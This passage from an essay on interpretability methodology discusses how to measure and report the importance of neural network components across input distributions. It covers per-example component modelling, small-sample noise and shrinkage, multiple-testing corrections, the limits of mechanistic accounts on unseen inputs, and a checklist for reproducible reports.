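The finest possible index is a single input. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, define component modelling as predicting a model's output on one example after the removal of any chosen set of components. They use a linear version:

> predicted output = b + sum of w over the components left in place

Every component has its own weight w for that example, and b is a constant. The output is the raw score for the right class minus the highest score for a wrong one. Suppose the formula gives 3.0 for a photograph with every component in place, and two components have weights of 0.8 and −0.3. Removing both should give 3.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.5.

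The team removed a random 5% or 10% of the components, recorded the output and repeated this 50,000 to 200,000 times, depending on the model. They then fitted the weights to these results by linear regression. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the components were 22,720 filters. When the team removed new random sets of 5% of them, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs. Adding up the effects of removing each filter alone gave a correlation of only 0.34. With the same weights, the correlation fell to 0.48 when the team removed 10% of the filters.

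A researcher can average these weights over any group of examples, and so can choose the groups after measuring. To compare two groups, Shah and colleagues divide the difference between a component's average weights by the standard error of that difference. With this statistic, they found eight filters that mattered for photographs of chain-link fences but not for other photographs. Ablating the eight lowered accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% and barely changed overall accuracy. The difference measured on photographs carried over to sketches, where ablating the same filters lowered accuracy on fences from 54.9% to 27.5%, again without changing overall accuracy.

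In another test, on photographs of birds, ablating 210 filters raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. A single importance score for each filter over all the photographs could easily have missed the harm these filters did to one group.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also defines the importance of parts of weight matrices separately for each input. A part is unimportant on an input if researchers can ablate it by any amount without changing the output.

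The drawback of such a detailed index is its size. One weight for each of 22,720 filters on each of 50,000 photographs is more than a billion numbers, and somebody still has to decide which groups to average over.

### Unknown inputs and small samples

Nobody can list every kind of input that a deployed model will receive. This is a serious objection to using the worst score, because readers can easily mistake it for a guarantee. It matters less for an index, which only records the inputs researchers have tested. An unindexed score has the same gaps, but readers can't see them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends also testing a method on deliberately different inputs and under conditions chosen to break it.

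Another objection is that finer indexing leaves less data for each score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of connections in GPT-2 small on one input at a time, and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. At that ratio, a score averaged over 1,000 inputs has a standard error of 1.6% of its value. If a researcher divides those inputs into 20 groups of 50, the standard error is about 7% for each group. That is accurate enough to detect a twofold difference between groups, but not a difference of a few percent.

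Gradient scores are noisier. Their standard deviation was often larger than their mean, and in those cases the standard error for 50 inputs is at least 14% of the mean. Components that matter on very few inputs are even harder to measure, as the example of one code input in a thousand showed.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using data from all the groups to estimate each group's score. Méloux and colleagues suggest shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards a more reliable one. Suppose a head scores 0.10 over all inputs and 0.30 on a dozen medical records. If a quarter of the variation between groups' scores is real and the rest is noise, the shrunken score for medical records is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.15. With more records, the shrunken score would move closer to the score measured on them.

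### Testing twenty contexts

The more distributions researchers test, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. If a head's importance never changes, and a researcher tests it in 20 contexts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

> 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

This assumes that the tests are independent. If they tend to err together, perhaps because they share a baseline measurement, the chance is lower.

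*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, where some activations correlate with whether a film review is positive.

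A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 contexts, the threshold for each test becomes 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm returns to about 5%. But each context then needs about 1.9 times as many inputs to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

This works if the researcher fixed the 20 contexts in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that researchers often scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go, which can make ordinary estimates misleading. It proposes uncertainty measures that stay valid no matter when the researcher stops. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, likewise calls for statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons.

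Multiple testing is a reason to report more about the inputs. A researcher who tries 20 contexts runs the same risk of finding a striking result by chance whether they publish all 20 or only the most striking one. Readers can allow for that risk only if the researcher publishes all 20.

Correction doesn't remove every false pattern, because some effects that are too large to be chance also appear in networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends repeating the analysis on altered versions of the network, such as one with scrambled weights. Twenty such versions are enough for a test at the 5% level.

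### Can a mechanistic account replace the index?

A score measured on one dataset may explain nothing general. Power and colleagues had the same worry about species, and hoped that studying how effects depend on context would lead to broader generalisations. A profile can support a general claim if the scores are similar on very different inputs, as head C's are. But we can't tell from head C's three equal scores why they are equal, and they would mislead anyone processing bank statements.

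The argument for a mechanistic account is that one rule can replace a long profile of importance scores on different inputs, and can also cover texts that nobody has tested. An induction head, for example, completes repeated patterns, so a researcher can estimate its importance on a new kind of text by counting repetitions.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues showed that a model's internals can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could reach perfect accuracy either by counting or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on a string like "())(", which has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested.

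Some models had a head whose attention, on familiar strings, separated the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. These models were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings, so the head's attention on familiar strings was a useful sign of how a model would behave on the new ones.

The same experiments, however, gave poor results for predicting when a component matters, which is a different task from predicting the model's behaviour. The team made every head spread its attention evenly, which removed the pattern. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average, but accuracy on new strings changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24.

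One type of head supported the nesting rule on the new strings, as expected. Surprisingly, models with the other type applied the rule better after the ablation, so the pattern that predicted the rule was interfering with it. About a quarter of the heads that were of this second type on familiar strings attended to different positions on the new ones, so an account of those heads based on familiar strings would have been wrong for the new strings.

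These are tiny models on an artificial task, but there is also a general reason for caution. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms can fit the same network. Two accounts may therefore give the same predictions on every input researchers have tried but different predictions on the next one. Even if the network does run one particular algorithm, as a realist may argue, researchers still need evidence that rules out the alternatives, and that evidence comes from particular inputs.

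A claim about when a component will matter is also a claim about inputs. For example, researchers must check "this head matters when text repeats" on text with and without repetition. Even formal verification usually covers a limited range of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes it as proving that a system has a desired property on any input "in a given distribution".

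Some importance scores can be reported without naming the inputs. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, for example, ablating it changes nothing on any input. A proof that covered every possible input would also justify leaving the inputs out, but no such proof exists for the components researchers usually care about. A well-tested account of what a component does can shorten the component's profile and suggest where to measure next, but the account's supporters still need to name the inputs they tested it on.

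### What a report should state

Naming the inputs isn't enough to make a score reproducible. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the "John" circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, giving the part of the network responsible and how widely the circuit spread. The table shows how often two analyses led to different statements, first with every setting free to vary and then with one held fixed.

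| Setting held fixed | Pairs of analyses that disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Type of stand-in value | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Cut-off for the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts that supplied the stand-in | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The most common statement was that the behaviour was in the early layers, and the next most common was that it was in the late layers. Differences in circuit size explained some of the disagreement, but even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs led to different statements about which layers were responsible.

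The inputs made the least difference here, but Mahale varied only the wording and the sample within a single task, so the study can't show how much a real change of distribution matters. The exact order of the other settings is also uncertain, because one of the four measures of success produced a circuit almost every time while the others usually failed, so it supplied over half of the results. Still, two researchers could clearly use the same prompts and reach opposite conclusions.

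A report of a component's importance should therefore state five things:

- **The inputs.** This means their source and number, the share of each kind, and any selection, such as keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly.
- **The replacement value.** If it is an average or comes from another input, the report should name the examples that supplied it, and say whether it stayed the same on every distribution.
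- **The measure.** Loss, accuracy and logit difference can give different rankings, and so can absolute and relative changes.
- **The variation between runs.** For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples of the inputs and, tentatively, an average overlap above 0.8. Their own circuits averaged only 0.56. Any claim that importance differs between distributions should also pass the earlier tests for a real change.
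- **The distributions tested without effect.** The report should list them and give the smallest effect that each test could reliably have detected, because a small sample can miss a large one.

For head A, such a report could be short. Replacing the head's output with zeros raised the loss by 0.60 on 2,000 medical records and by 0.20 on 2,000 code files, and neither figure changed by more than 0.03 across ten new samples. It had no detectable effect on 2,000 passages of prose, in a test that would probably have detected a rise of 0.02. Nobody has tested the head on any other kind of text.
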